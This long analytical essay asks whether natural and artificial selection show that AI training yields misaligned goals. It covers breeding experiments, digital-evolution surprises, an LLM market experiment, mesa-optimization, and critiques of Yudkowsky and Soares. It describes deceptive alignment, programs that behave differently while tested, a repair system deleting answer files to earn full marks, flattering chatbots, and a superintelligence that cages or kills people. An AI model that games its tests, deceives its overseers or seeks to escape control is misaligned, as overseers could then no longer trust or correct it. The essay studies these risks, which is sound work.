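Cannell replied that a gene could do very well by this measure while reducing a population from a million to ten, or even to nothing, which everyone would call an evolutionary failure. But the caged mosquitoes died out in this way while selection worked as it always does. Benson-Tilsen's measure is therefore better for describing what selection favours. Whether things have turned out well for the species is a separate question, and Cannell's measure is better for answering it.

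Cannell also pointed out that some people seem to pursue genetic success. Some men donate sperm prolifically for little or no money, and a few have committed crimes to do so. Benson-Tilsen accepted some of these examples but considered them very rare. The Swedish study supports this, since people had, on average, far fewer children than would have maximized their fitness. It doesn't show how many of them could comfortably have raised more.

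During the debate, Benson-Tilsen gave up part of his original claim. He no longer thought it made sense to call humans "misaligned with evolution", because evolution does not plan and has no preferences about the future. He proposed the term "selection-misalignment" for cases where a process selects strongly for one thing and produces a planner that pursues another. Cannell continued to describe evolution as an optimizer whose goal is fitness. The concession only slightly weakens Benson-Tilsen's side, because the evidence about what people want is the same whether or not evolution has a goal.

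### Was fitness ever the target?

Sotala doubts that humans were selected for fitness. Suppose a breeder has 100 moths and wants paler ones. Thirty-six carry two copies of an allele for pale wings, 48 carry one, and 16 carry none. The breeder keeps all the moths with two copies, three quarters of those with one, and half of those with none. If each chosen moth contributes equally to the next generation, the pale allele rises from 60% to 67.5%. A biologist could calculate that the pale allele was about 1.4 times as fit as the other allele, but the breeder was selecting for pale wings, and the fitness figures only measure how strong that selection was.

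The traits that selection favours keep changing in nature, too. When soot blackened English cities, birds spotted pale peppered moths more easily, and dark ones became common. After the air became cleaner, pale ones became common again. Sotala thinks it is more informative to say that selection favoured dark wings and then pale ones than that it favoured fitness throughout.

Natural selection favoured wanting to have sex, care for one's children, make friends and gain status, among much else, and people still want all of these. Sotala cites a 2022 survey in which 78% of respondents had children or wanted them. Family size has also always depended on circumstances. Foragers, for whom children are a burden, tend to have fewer than farmers, who can put them to work. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that wealth is returning people to a forager's way of life. If so, small families may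 be what human psychology has always produced in such conditions.

Sotala is right that fitness is not a trait like wing colour, and that human desires have changed less than human behaviour. But the moths had a breeder with a purpose, which wild animals don't have. The common feature of the traits favoured by natural selection is that their carriers left more copies than their rivals. Whether people still want what selection favoured therefore depends on how generally it is described. They still have most of the particular desires, but they never had a desire to leave more copies than their rivals. Yudkowsky would agree with both statements.

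### Molecules, traits and descendants

In *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, peralice challenges the assumption that genetic success means making more of a certain molecule. If that were true, animals would fill their cells with spare copies of their DNA, since this would take few resources. They don't, and human red blood cells even discard the copy they start with. Selection favours heritable traits, and DNA matters because it carries them. Most people want a future with many people who resemble them in body and mind, so peralice concludes that most people want their genes passed on to a fair extent.

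The point about molecules is correct, and it weakens Soares's question about children in silicon, because a parent who didn't mind losing the DNA might still care about the traits. But it doesn't establish the larger conclusion. Selection acts on the variants that differ between people, and people can want many humans to exist in the future without caring whose variants those humans carry. Someone who hopes that humanity will flourish but has no children does little to spread their own variants.

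Peralice also argues that a stronger urge to reproduce might have left fewer humans alive today. People driven by curiosity, status and comfort built the industrial economy that feeds today's population, and people who thought only of having babies might not have built it. One reader objected that nobody could measure this effect, whereas the number of babies people have is easy to measure and is well below the number they could have. Peralice's argument is plausible for the distant past, when a little more curiosity and a little less lust may have been worthwhile, but it is hard to see how it would apply to a modern couple deciding whether to have a third child.

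### The next few generations

The success Cannell describes is recent and may not last. Benson-Tilsen called it temporary, expecting that people with more power over their circumstances would eventually use that power for things other than making DNA. Cannell answered that this assumes the conclusion, and that only the historical record should count. The record has since become less favourable, with world fertility now probably below replacement. But a few decades of low birth rates don't show that humans are heading for extinction, and peralice points out that endless population growth once looked just as certain.

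Selection might reverse the decline by itself. If some people want large families and their children do too, their descendants will gradually replace everyone else's. Suppose that 1% of a population has four surviving children per woman and the rest have 1.5, and that all children go on to have families the same size as their parents'. The population shrinks for four generations, to about 47% of its original size, and then grows. After seven generations it is larger than when it started.

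The recovery depends on children copying their parents. If half the children in the large families adopted the majority's habits instead, the minority would stop growing, and the whole population would shrink towards 5% of its original size. Real children don't copy their parents very closely. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* cites an early study of the British upper classes in which the correlation between mothers' and daughters' family sizes was between 0.04 and 0.21. Even at 0.21, a mother's family size accounted for only about 4% of the variation among daughters. Part of the resemblance probably comes from upbringing, which can change much faster than genes.

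Birth rates have risen for sustained periods only a few times in recent history, chiefly after economic crises and major wars, according to *Downside of Fertility*. None of these rises required genetic change. A recovery in birth rates through genetic change would take many generations, and laws, technology and customs could all change several times before it had much effect.

Even a complete recovery would not require anyone to care about gene frequencies. People who loved having children would become more common, and their love of children would be a proxy like the others. Yudkowsky and Benson-Tilsen both think that selection might, over a much longer period, produce people who deliberately pursue genetic fitness. There is no evidence yet that it has done so on any scale.

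## What happens when people set the criterion for selection?

Artificial selection, in which people decide what reproduces, is a better test than natural selection of whether selecting for something produces what the selector wanted. If a farmer breeds from the cows that give the most milk, anyone can check whether the next generation gives more milk and what else has changed. Natural selection has no purpose to check the results against, which is partly why people can argue over whether small families count as its failure. Artificial selection is also closer to AI training, where a company chooses the loss or the reward.

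### Traits that change together

Suppose a breeder wants cattle with shorter horns, and some of the alleles that shorten horns also make the animals smaller. Breeding for short horns will then produce smaller cattle, even if the breeder ignores size. This is called a correlated response, in which selection on one trait also changes another trait linked to it.

Russell Lande published an equation in 1979 that predicts the size of such changes over one generation:

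$$\Delta \bar{\mathbf z} = \mathbf G \boldsymbol\beta$$

Here $\Delta \bar{\mathbf z}$ lists the change in each trait's average. The selection gradient $\boldsymbol\beta$ lists how much relative fitness changes with each trait when the others stay the same. The diagonal entries of the matrix $\mathbf G$ are the heritable variances of the traits, and the other entries are the heritable covariances between them.

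Let horn length and body weight each have a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.8, and let the breeder select against long horns with a gradient of $-0.5$, ignoring weight. Then

$$\begin{pmatrix}\Delta \bar z_{\text{horns}}\\ \Delta \bar z_{\text{weight}}\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.8\\ 0.8 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}-0.5\\ 0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}-0.5\\ -0.4\end{pmatrix}$$

Horn length falls by 0.5 units, and weight falls by 0.4 units without any selection on it.

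LibreTexts' *The Response of Multiple Traits to Selection* describes an experiment on stalk-eyed flies. From every 50 males, Gerald Wilkinson bred the 10 with the longest eye stalks for their body size in some lines and the 10 with the shortest in others. He picked the females at random. After ten generations, the ratio of eye-stalk to body length averaged 1.29 in males of the long-stalked lines and 1.14 in males of the short-stalked lines. The females had diverged too, averaging 0.90 and 0.82.

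A trait can even change in the opposite direction from the one selection favours. Of 634 medium ground finches measured in 1976, only 15% survived to 1977. Selection strongly favoured heavy birds with deep bills and, if anything, slightly favoured short bills. But large finches tend to have long bills, so average bill length rose from 10.63 to 10.95 millimetres in the next generation.

Correlated responses to selection have caused problems for farmers. According to *A Hypothesis and Review of the Relationship between Selection for Improved Production*, breeding pigs for fast, lean growth favoured lines that were more fearful and more prone to a stress syndrome. Changes in the pigs' muscle also made the meat poorer.

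### Choosing hens or choosing cages

Muir's hens are the best-known case of a breeder changing the criterion and getting a very different animal. When Muir selected whole cages, mortality fell sharply. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) reports that yearly egg production rose from 91 to 237 eggs per hen housed between the second generation and the sixth. Most of the gain came from hens staying alive. Average survival roughly doubled, from 169 to 348 days, while the share of days on which living hens laid an egg rose from 52% to 68%. By the end, hens in shared cages died about as often as unselected hens that lived alone, so they can hardly have been killing one another.

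Commercial breeders had instead ranked birds by egg production in single-bird cages, where hens cannot peck each other. In *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* (2014), Muir, Cheng and Croney compared three stocks: Muir's line, an unselected control line, and a newer sample of the commercial strain from which both had come. Among hens housed alone, the commercial strain laid the most eggs. In cages of twelve, Muir's line laid the most, and by 58 weeks of age 89% of the commercial hens had died, compared with 54% of the control line and 20% of Muir's.

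*Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* calls this a direct comparison of individual and group selection, which slightly overstates it. A company had bred the commercial strain on its own schedule, not as a parallel arm of Muir's experiment. The hens also had intact beaks and full light, whereas egg farms trimmed beaks and dimmed the lights to prevent this kind of killing. Still, the reversal between single and shared cages is hard to explain unless breeding hens for their performance alone in a cage had made them more harmful to their cagemates.

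Breeders now have a formula for this. Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014), in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects*, separate the effect of a hen's genes on its own survival, $A_D$, from their effect on each cage mate's survival, $A_S$. In a cage of $n$ hens, the total effect is

$$A_D + (n-1)A_S$$

Suppose one hen in a cage of nine has genes that add 10 days to its own life and subtract 2 days from the life of each of its eight companions. The total effect on the cage is $10 - 8 \times 2 = -6$ days of life. A breeder who selects long-lived hens will pick this one, and lives will get shorter on average.

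Selecting the longest-lived hens shortens average survival only if those hens tend to harm the others. In one such crossbred population, Ellen and colleagues calculated that choosing the longest-lived individuals from cages of unrelated hens would shorten average survival by 8.1 days per generation, while choosing the best cages of full sisters would lengthen it by 24.1 days. In a purebred population without this conflict, they calculated that choosing the best individuals would add 9.7 days, even among unrelated hens.

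The quail experiment is a cleaner test than the one with hens because its two treatments had only one planned difference. Muir and two colleagues selected quail for body weight at 43 days, using the same feed, crowding and statistical ranking in both treatments, but birds shared cages with half-siblings in one and with unrelated birds in the other. Weight rose by 1.30 grams per round of breeding in the half-sibling treatment and by 0.13 grams in the other, which was not distinguishable from no change. In the half-sibling cages, a quail with genes for bullying its cage mates bullied its relatives, which lowered the family's ranking.

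Progress was slower when breeders tried to reduce cannibalism within a company's normal operations. Ellen and colleagues describe a project in which hens bred for high survival outlived those bred for low survival by 26 to 29 days. The high-survival hens lived 13 and 19 days longer than unselected hens in two of the generations compared, but 12 days less in another. The breeders had to choose parents before they knew much about how long the birds would live. Cannibalism also depends heavily on lighting, crowding and climate.

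### Tame foxes

The Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred tame foxes by selecting for tameness alone. He began in 1959 with 30 males and 100 vixens, most of them from a fur farm in Estonia. *Early Canid Domestication* (Trut, 1999) describes the procedure. An experimenter offers a month-old pup food by hand while trying to stroke it, and repeats the test monthly until the pup is six or seven months old. The team then grades the foxes and lets only the tamest breed, in later years about 4–5% of males and 20% of females. Nobody trains the foxes, and most have only brief contact with people.

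By the sixth generation, some foxes were so friendly that the team added a new top grade, the "domesticated elite". These foxes whimper for attention and lick the experimenters. They made up 18% of pups in the tenth generation, 35% in the twentieth, and 70–80% of the population when Trut wrote, after 30 to 35 generations. The tameness seems to extend beyond the test. Foxes that escaped from the farm came back days later, and the few that people raised at home were good-tempered pets.

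The foxes are also famous for traits nobody selected, such as floppy ears, curled tails and white patches. Trut attributes these to genes that affect both behaviour and early development. Lord, Larson and colleagues doubt this in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (2019). They traced the foxes' ancestry to fur farms in eastern Canada, where breeders had kept foxes since the nineteenth century and several of the supposed side effects had already appeared. White patches occurred in 12% of the selected foxes and 1% of unselected ones, but both populations descended from so few animals that chance could explain even a large gap. Ears slow to stand up were rare in both populations, at 0.23% and 0.17%.

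Despite this criticism, Lord and colleagues accept the main result, that the selected foxes inherit a different temperament. They point out, though, that Belyaev started with unusually friendly animals, which helps explain why the change was so fast. The foxes are therefore a good example of a breeder getting the intended trait, but it is doubtful whether they also show a correlated response.

Trut's group expected tame foxes to breed at any time of year, as dogs can. A few vixens did mate out of season, but none of the pups from these matings survived to adulthood. Fur farmers had also tried for decades to breed foxes that reproduced more than once a year, without success. Trut's explanation is that natural selection left foxes with little or no genetic variation in when they breed. In Lande's equation, a trait with no heritable variance does not respond to selection, however strict the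 breeder is.

### Evolution inside computers

Researchers can breed computer programs too. In digital evolution, a computer copies programs or simulated creatures with random changes. In most engineering uses, it keeps those that score highest on a fitness function, which someone has written to describe the goal. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts of results that surprised the researchers. Lehman, Clune and colleagues had asked for surprises, so the collection is very informative about how digital evolution goes wrong, but it can't show how often that happens.

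In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of blocks and scored them by their average ground speed over ten seconds. He hoped they would evolve legs or a snake-like wriggle. Instead, they evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over, and some somersaulted to travel further. He solved the problem by giving each creature time to topple before he started measuring.

GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software, keeps the versions of a program that pass the most tests. When researchers gave it a broken sorting program and tested whether the output was in order, it produced a version that always returned an empty list, which the tests counted as sorted. In another experiment, one version deleted the files that held the correct answers, and the scoring code then gave every version full marks.

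Charles Ofria was studying self-copying programs that could copy themselves faster by performing certain tasks. To stop the population from getting faster, he had the system pause at every mutation, measure the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and delete any mutant that was faster than its parent. Speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and programs had evolved that stopped copying themselves when they received those inputs. The system therefore didn't delete them, even though they copied themselves faster than their ancestors in the main population.

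Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the main environment. This slowed the rise in speed but didn't stop it, because programs evolved that performed the useful tasks only some of the time. A program that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and could still run faster afterwards. Ofria finally stopped the rise by tracking copying speeds in the main population and deleting any program that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

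The test removed mutants that were fast while being tested, and ordinary competition favoured those that were fast afterwards. Mutants that were slow during the test and fast afterwards therefore spread, without any of the programs needing to know that it was being tested.

Repairs like these usually worked. GenProg produced properly fixed programs once the researchers had closed the loopholes. One exception was a search by William Punch and a group of physicists for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. Evolution put all the atoms at the same point. After the physicists corrected their model, evolution produced another physically impossible arrangement, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

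### A market for arithmetic

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with language models. Each run had 20 agents and lasted 25 rounds. In every round, all the agents received the same arithmetic problem, such as $(60494 \times 65125) - (15306 \times 43936)$. The agents all used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the question.

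Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, they paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. In the other, they paid 1 unit for each token they wrote, with no fines for wrong answers. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and left the population. To replace it, the researchers picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had the model rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation".

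Neither the agents nor the model that rewrote the prompts had access to the payment rules. The agents also had no access to their own results and no memory of earlier rounds. Any adaptation therefore had to come from differences in which prompts survived and were copied.

The two markets were about equally hard on the starting population. An agent with 37% accuracy lost an average of 215 units a round in the first market, which imposed fines, and an agent that wrote 309 tokens lost 209 in the second, which charged for tokens. Either agent would go bankrupt in about five rounds. To break even, an agent needed 80% accuracy in the first market or answers of no more than 100 tokens in the second.

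Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a neutral condition without money. In each round they removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen prompts. This condition shows what repeated rewriting does without selection. The table gives averages over ten runs of each condition.

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Original lineages left | Final agents in the largest lineage |
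|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 | 47% |
| Charge for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 | 93% |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 | 32% |

Selection produced agents that were right almost every time in one market and almost never in the other. Where tokens cost money, nothing in the rules rewarded wrong answers. The rules simply ignored accuracy, and accuracy collapsed. The model does better at arithmetic when it writes out the steps, and writing out the steps takes tokens. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82, and it was similar within each condition. (This is close to the 0.8 in the cattle example by coincidence, and a correlation among agents is not quite the same thing as the heritable covariance in Lande's equation.)

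In the market with fines, the evolved prompts included instructions such as "Double-check your calculations". In the market where tokens cost money, they included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs of that market, every agent alive at the end descended from a single founder. The average agent still lost money, since answers of 160 tokens lose 60 units a round.

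Accuracy also rose in the neutral condition, from 38% to 67%, although with only ten runs the rise was not statistically significant. Rewriting may make prompts more elaborate, and elaborate prompts may encourage careful work. If so, some of the improvement in the market with fines came from rewriting rather than selection. Rewriting probably contributed less there than the neutral figures suggest, because the market with fines replaced an average of only 0.74 agents a round and so rewrote far fewer prompts. Final accuracy was still significantly higher with fines than in the neutral condition, but token use was not. Where tokens cost money, both accuracy and token use ended well below the neutral level, so selection must have overcome any tendency towards longer answers.

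The collapse in accuracy is unsurprising given how language models do arithmetic, and Pilgrim and colleagues chose the task because they knew the two traits were linked. They used one model and adjusted some settings in a pilot. The customer in their market paid full price for wrong answers and never stopped buying. They accept that bad agents are less likely to prosper where customers check the work, but many customers can't or don't. The experiment is best read as a demonstration that selection can ruin an unmeasured trait in language-model agents without any agent planning it. It provides little evidence of how often this will happen in real markets.

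### What separates the successes from the failures

Belyaev's team wanted foxes that were friendly to people, and it tested almost exactly that by having people approach the foxes repeatedly and at different ages. The egg companies wanted hens that would do well on farms but measured each hen alone, so they missed the damage hens do to each other, which mattered most in a crowded cage. Muir's criterion was no more sophisticated, but it worked because a cage's total includes that damage.

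A realistic test was not enough for Ofria, though, because a second kind of selection favoured speed in the programs. Belyaev's foxes faced no comparable selection. A fox that was friendly only during tests would have passed them, but would have had no advantage over a fox that was friendly all the time. The foxes are therefore an encouraging precedent for breeding cooperative AI systems only where nothing outside the test rewards uncooperative behaviour.

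Adding a neglected trait to the criterion can protect that trait, but it slows change in the original one. The cattle breeder can keep the animals' weight constant by also selecting for heavier ones, with a gradient of 0.4. The two effects on weight cancel, since $0.8 \times (-0.5) + 0.4 = 0$, but horn length falls by only $0.5 - 0.8 \times 0.4 = 0.18$ units per generation instead of 0.5. A company that wants answers to be both cheap and correct faces the same kind of trade-off, and Pilgrim and colleagues suggest testing a market that prices both.

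A breeder can add a trait to the criterion only after noticing that it matters, and the scores may not show that it is missing. Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump, scoring them by how far the block that started out lowest rose above the ground. Some creatures improved on earlier jumps almost tenfold. When Krcah watched them, he saw that they were long poles with a heavy block on top. They toppled head first and swung their feet into the air without jumping.

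## How is evolution used to argue that AI will be misaligned?

Krcah's toppling poles scored well without jumping, but no one thinks they had goals. The argument from evolution to AI misalignment is about systems that do have goals. Some writers use human evolution to show only that an AI can end up with goals other than its training criterion. Others conclude that it almost certainly will, which requires much more evidence.

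### Three strengths of the argument

The weakest version concerns what is possible:

1. Natural selection favoured genetic fitness, and it produced humans, who pursue other goals.
2. AI training, like natural selection, strengthens whatever performs well and does not directly write goals into its product.
3. Training can therefore produce an AI whose goals differ from its training criterion.

A stronger version says that this is the default, meaning that it will usually happen unless developers do something special to prevent it. That requires two more premises:

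4. Many different goals lead to equally good performance in training, and training seldom settles on the one that matches the criterion.
5. In new conditions, those goals lead to different behaviour.

The strongest version says that misalignment is nearly certain with present methods, and it needs a further premise:

6. Developers cannot find and correct the differences that matter before the AI is too powerful for them to correct.

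This conclusion is only about the AI's goals. The prediction that everyone will die requires further assumptions, including that someone builds such a system and that nothing stops it.

Hubinger and colleagues assert the weakest version and offer arguments for the middle one. But they wrote in 2019 that nobody understood the problem well enough to know how hard it would be to solve. *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* describes people who conclude from "the one case we have" of a process creating general intelligence that alignment doesn't happen by default. Yudkowsky and Soares hold the strongest version. Their 2025 book, as quoted in *IABIED Book Review*, calls a mature AI's preferences "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", no matter how the AI was trained.

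### Optimizers that produce optimizers

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because the person who designed it did the searching. Gradient descent is an optimizer, because it searches for parameters that lower the loss. The network it produces usually isn't one, but a network could become one by learning to predict the results of several plans and choose the best.

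When the trained network itself performs a search, there are two optimizers. Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the base optimizer and the network a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word they give as the opposite of "meta". Programmers choose the base optimizer's objective but not the mesa-optimizer's, which is whatever training happened to produce. In the comparison with evolution, natural selection is the base optimizer and human brains are mesa-optimizers.

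They use a simple model to explain why training might produce a mesa-optimizer. Suppose an AI will face $N$ kinds of situation, each needing a different strategy. Training can supply $P$ bits of "optimization power", where each bit halves the number of strategies still under consideration. Building a search procedure that supplies $x$ bits in any situation uses up $f(x)$ of the total, and training divides the rest among the situations. Each situation then gets

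$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

Let $P = 100$ and, for illustration, $f(x) = x^2$. With two kinds of situation, the best value of $x$ is 1, and the network's own search supplies 1 of the 50.5 bits each situation gets. With ten, the best value is 5, and search supplies 5 of 12.5 bits. With twenty, search supplies all of the bits. More variety therefore favours systems that work out what to do as each situation arises. Plants rely on fixed responses, while people can plan for situations that none of their ancestors met.

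Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model makes questionable assumptions. The model shows why a mesa-optimizer would be useful, but not that gradient descent can find one. Changing Lanes' *Book Review* similarly complains that Yudkowsky and Soares never establish that a capable AI must come to want things. The reviewer later noted an experiment by the AI company Anthropic that might be an early sign of this. All three versions of the argument are about AI systems with goals, so each needs an answer to this complaint. One answer is that companies are deliberately building systems that can pursue goals and carry out long plans.

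### Why the goals might differ

Suppose training does produce a mesa-optimizer. Write $\pi$ for a policy, which is a way of choosing actions, and $\theta$ for the network's parameters. Hubinger and colleagues summarize the relationship between the two objectives as

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \operatorname{E}\left[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\right], \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \operatorname{E}\left[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\right]$$

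The network selects the policy that does best by its own objective, $O_{\text{mesa}}$, and training selects the parameters whose policy does best by the base objective, $O_{\text{base}}$. Training never scores $O_{\text{mesa}}$ itself, so it can select a network with any objective that leads to actions that score well on $O_{\text{base}}$.

Their example is an AI that is rewarded for reaching a door in a maze, where every door in training is red. During training, an AI that seeks doors and an AI that seeks red things earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and a few red objects, the first goes to the door and the second to the red objects. This kind of failure is worrying in a powerful system because the AI keeps its skills, as the second AI is still good at navigating mazes.

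Training can fail to separate two goals even when the data contains enough information to tell them apart. Suppose pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the AI gets its reward when the lamp lights. The delay shows that the reward is for light. But an AI that wants light and an AI that just wants to press the button both press it as often as they can, so they get the same reward.

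A proxy can even have an advantage over the real criterion. A child who dislikes pain doesn't have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly reduces its chance of reproducing twenty years later. Early humans also had no way to discover DNA, so selection would have had to build in the concept for them to pursue genetic fitness directly.

The point about DNA may not apply to a language model, which can read about how companies train language models. But a model could know what its training rewards without adopting that as its goal. If it had some other goal, it might use this knowledge to do what training rewards for as long as that served its own goal. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment and consider it one of the most dangerous possibilities.

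None of these arguments needs evolution as a premise. Hubinger and colleagues call the comparison "to some extent, an existence proof", but the red-door example is enough to show that a learned goal can differ from the training criterion. Human evolution adds a case in which selection produced generally intelligent beings.

### Only one example

In *The Standard Analogy*, the pessimist, Doomimir, keeps returning to human evolution because it is "our only example" of an outer process producing general intelligence. One example is enough to show that something can happen, but it is much weaker evidence of how often it happens. If such processes produced aligned minds nine times in ten, a single example would still have a one in ten chance of being a failure.

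Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula from probability theory, gives a rough idea of how much evidence one case provides. Someone who first considered every possible failure rate equally likely, and then saw one failure in one trial, should put the chance of failure in the next trial at two thirds. That would be alarming but far from near-certain, and it assumes that training an AI is a second trial of the same kind as human evolution.

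The usual reply is that evolution only illustrates a more general point, which is that good performance in training does not determine behaviour in new conditions. Suppose a program should return whatever number it receives, and the training examples are 0, 1 and 2. Every function of the form

$$g(x) = x + c\,x(x-1)(x-2)$$

is exactly right on all three, whatever the value of $c$. Given the input 3, it returns $3 + 6c$, which could be any number at all.

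This is true of every finite set of examples, which is a problem for anyone using it as a forecast. By the same reasoning, machine learning should hardly ever work, because infinitely many functions fit the training data and fail everywhere else. Yet large networks routinely do well on examples they were not trained on. *IABIED Book Review* reports the critics' explanation, that gradient descent strongly favours functions that generalize rather than picking at random from those that fit. Even Doomimir accepts a version of this for arithmetic, guessing that the shortest program that does a certain kind of arithmetic correctly on numbers up to a googol (a 1 followed by 100 zeros) would also be right on larger ones.

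The middle version therefore depends on which goals training favours, which can't be determined by counting the possible goals. Hubinger and colleagues expect that several wrong goals will usually be simpler than the right one, which would make them easier for training to find. Optimists argue that language models learn from an enormous amount of text full of human values, so a goal like helping people may be simple for them. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, from their book's online supplement, that a system can predict what drunk people will say without getting drunk, and could likewise understand friendliness without being friendly. Their reply is a good reason not to treat knowledge of human values as proof of good intentions, but it doesn't show that training tends to produce bad ones. Showing that misalignment is the default would require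 evidence about the goals that real training methods produce.

### Sucralose and the chatbot

Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training to evolution in a chapter called "You Don't Get What You Train For". In their story, two aliens try to predict what humans will want once they have evolved. One expects people to eat only nutritious food and to have sex only to produce children. The other expects them to want tasty food and the company of loved ones for their own sake, even after they understand genetics. The second alien is proved right when humans invent sucralose and contraception.

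*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another page of the online supplement, adds the example of squirrels, which hoard nuts but, as far as anyone knows, don't plan for winter. As with the human taste for sugar, selection could produce an instinct much more easily than an understanding of what the behaviour was for.

Yudkowsky and Soares think gradient descent also tends to settle on whatever mechanism most easily improves performance. Chatbot training can equally reward a desire to help users and a desire for their approval, and Yudkowsky and Soares take the way recent chatbots flatter users as a sign that training has instilled something closer to the desire for approval.

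The chapter also imagines a chatbot called Mink, whose makers train it to delight users so that they keep paying. Scott Alexander's *Book Review*, on Astral Codex Ten, describes four versions of what happens when Mink becomes superintelligent. In the simplest, Mink cages people and forces them to chat happily with it all day. With one minor complication in how training shaped its preferences, Mink prefers artificial companions and kills the humans. With a "modest" complication, it likes certain meaningless strings of text better than any conversation, much as some people come to prefer opioids to ordinary pleasures. With a big one, it prefers angry companions to happy ones. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a real AI to have many complications of various sizes.

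These stories are meant to show that nobody could predict a powerful AI's preferences from its training. Simplicia, the optimist in Davis's dialogue, disputes that human preferences were unpredictable. She thinks aliens who studied our ancestors could have predicted that people with technology would care about "sex and sugar and fun" more than gene frequencies. The book's parable partly supports her, since one of its aliens correctly predicts that humans will follow their tastes. But that prediction doesn't specify what those tastes will lead humans to invent. Even a prediction this general about an AI would require knowing which tastes it has.

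*IABIED Book Review* uses a lottery to explain how someone can be nearly certain of a bad outcome while calling the outcome unpredictable. Nobody knows the winning number, but each player can be almost sure of losing. The comparison only works if acceptable goals are a tiny share of those an AI might end up with. Doomimir supposes that a survivable future requires getting 100 bits of the AI's goals right, which a random draw would do about once in $10^{30}$ attempts.

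Simplicia doubts that the target is so small. She asks how much it would matter if an approximate reconstruction of a lost Shakespeare play got some lines wrong. The lottery comparison also has the same weakness as counting functions, because training is not a random draw. Doomimir accepts that training might supply a few of the 100 bits, but doesn't explain why it couldn't supply most of them.

### Developers are trying, and evolution wasn't

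The philosopher William MacAskill takes the risk of an AI takeover seriously but rejects the book's near-certainty. He objects that developers are trying to make AIs that behave as intended in new environments, whereas evolution was not, in any meaningful sense, trying to make creatures that would maximize their fitness in new environments. Developers can test an AI in a wide range of situations, including ones chosen to make it fail, adjust it in detail, and partly examine its workings. They can also train it not to seek power, whereas evolution often rewarded power-seeking.

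An AI trained in mazes where the doors are red might learn to seek red things instead of doors. Developers who want it to seek doors can add blue doors and red chairs to the training mazes, so that an AI that seeks red things stops earning rewards. No one adjusted our ancestors' environment in this way. For example, no one added sucralose, which tastes sweet but has almost no calories, to distinguish those who wanted calories from those who wanted sweetness.

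A defender of the book replied that MacAskill had misstated its argument. According to the defender, the comparison with evolution supports only the claim that even a single training run shapes preferences in complicated ways that nobody understands well. The book reaches near-certainty by adding that some of these complications are hard to notice and hard to fix, and that some may appear only after an AI has learned a great deal, reflected on its goals or built other AIs. If so, MacAskill's list of what developers can do challenges those added premises rather than the comparison with evolution.

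Critics of this reply pointed out that the book doesn't carefully separate a training run from the rest of development, and that few readers would interpret it so narrowly. That seems fair, but the reply does identify what the two sides disagree about. Developers' good intentions change an AI only through the tests and corrections they carry out. For example, a developer can vary the colour of the doors only after realizing that colour might matter.

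Bentham's Bulldog, a philosophy blogger, similarly objects that evolution selected for fitness and never for organisms that explicitly cared about fitness, and that stronger selection for caring would presumably have produced it. But AI training usually has the same limitation, because it rewards what a system does and can't directly reward why the system does it. To select for the right motive, developers would need situations in which the wrong motive leads to different behaviour, or a reliable way to read motives from the network.

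An AI's behavior in some situations is very hard to test. Simplicia argues that if people bred dogs for intelligence as well as loyalty, the dogs would probably stay roughly loyal as they became smarter than humans. But no breeder has observed dogs that could do without people. The equivalent test for an AI would be to give it a real opportunity to take over. No company could do that safely, and a capable system might recognize a staged opportunity. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe, because engineers can test a probe on the ground but often can't repair it after launch.

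### From "can" to "almost certainly will"

In *More Was Possible* (2025), Collier agrees that advanced AI could be very dangerous but finds the book's certainty unsupported. Collier thinks that certainty depends on AI jumping suddenly from below human ability to far above it, which the book barely argues for. If progress is continuous, even if fast, researchers can learn from each generation of systems and will have more than one chance to get alignment right. Yudkowsky replied that the argument doesn't need a sudden jump.

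Yudkowsky is right about the weaker versions of the argument, which include no claim about the speed of progress. But speed matters more than he allows if the argument is meant to establish near-certainty. Even if an AI's abilities grow smoothly, there could be a point after which nobody can correct it, but gradual growth gives people more opportunities to notice failures in weaker systems first.

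Collier also notes that Yudkowsky reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he expected programmers to write an AI's code by hand. The book now argues that AIs will have alien values partly because companies grow them through training instead of designing them. His earlier view suggests that the comparison with evolution is not the main reason for his confidence, though it doesn't refute the book's argument, since a conclusion can have two independent supports.

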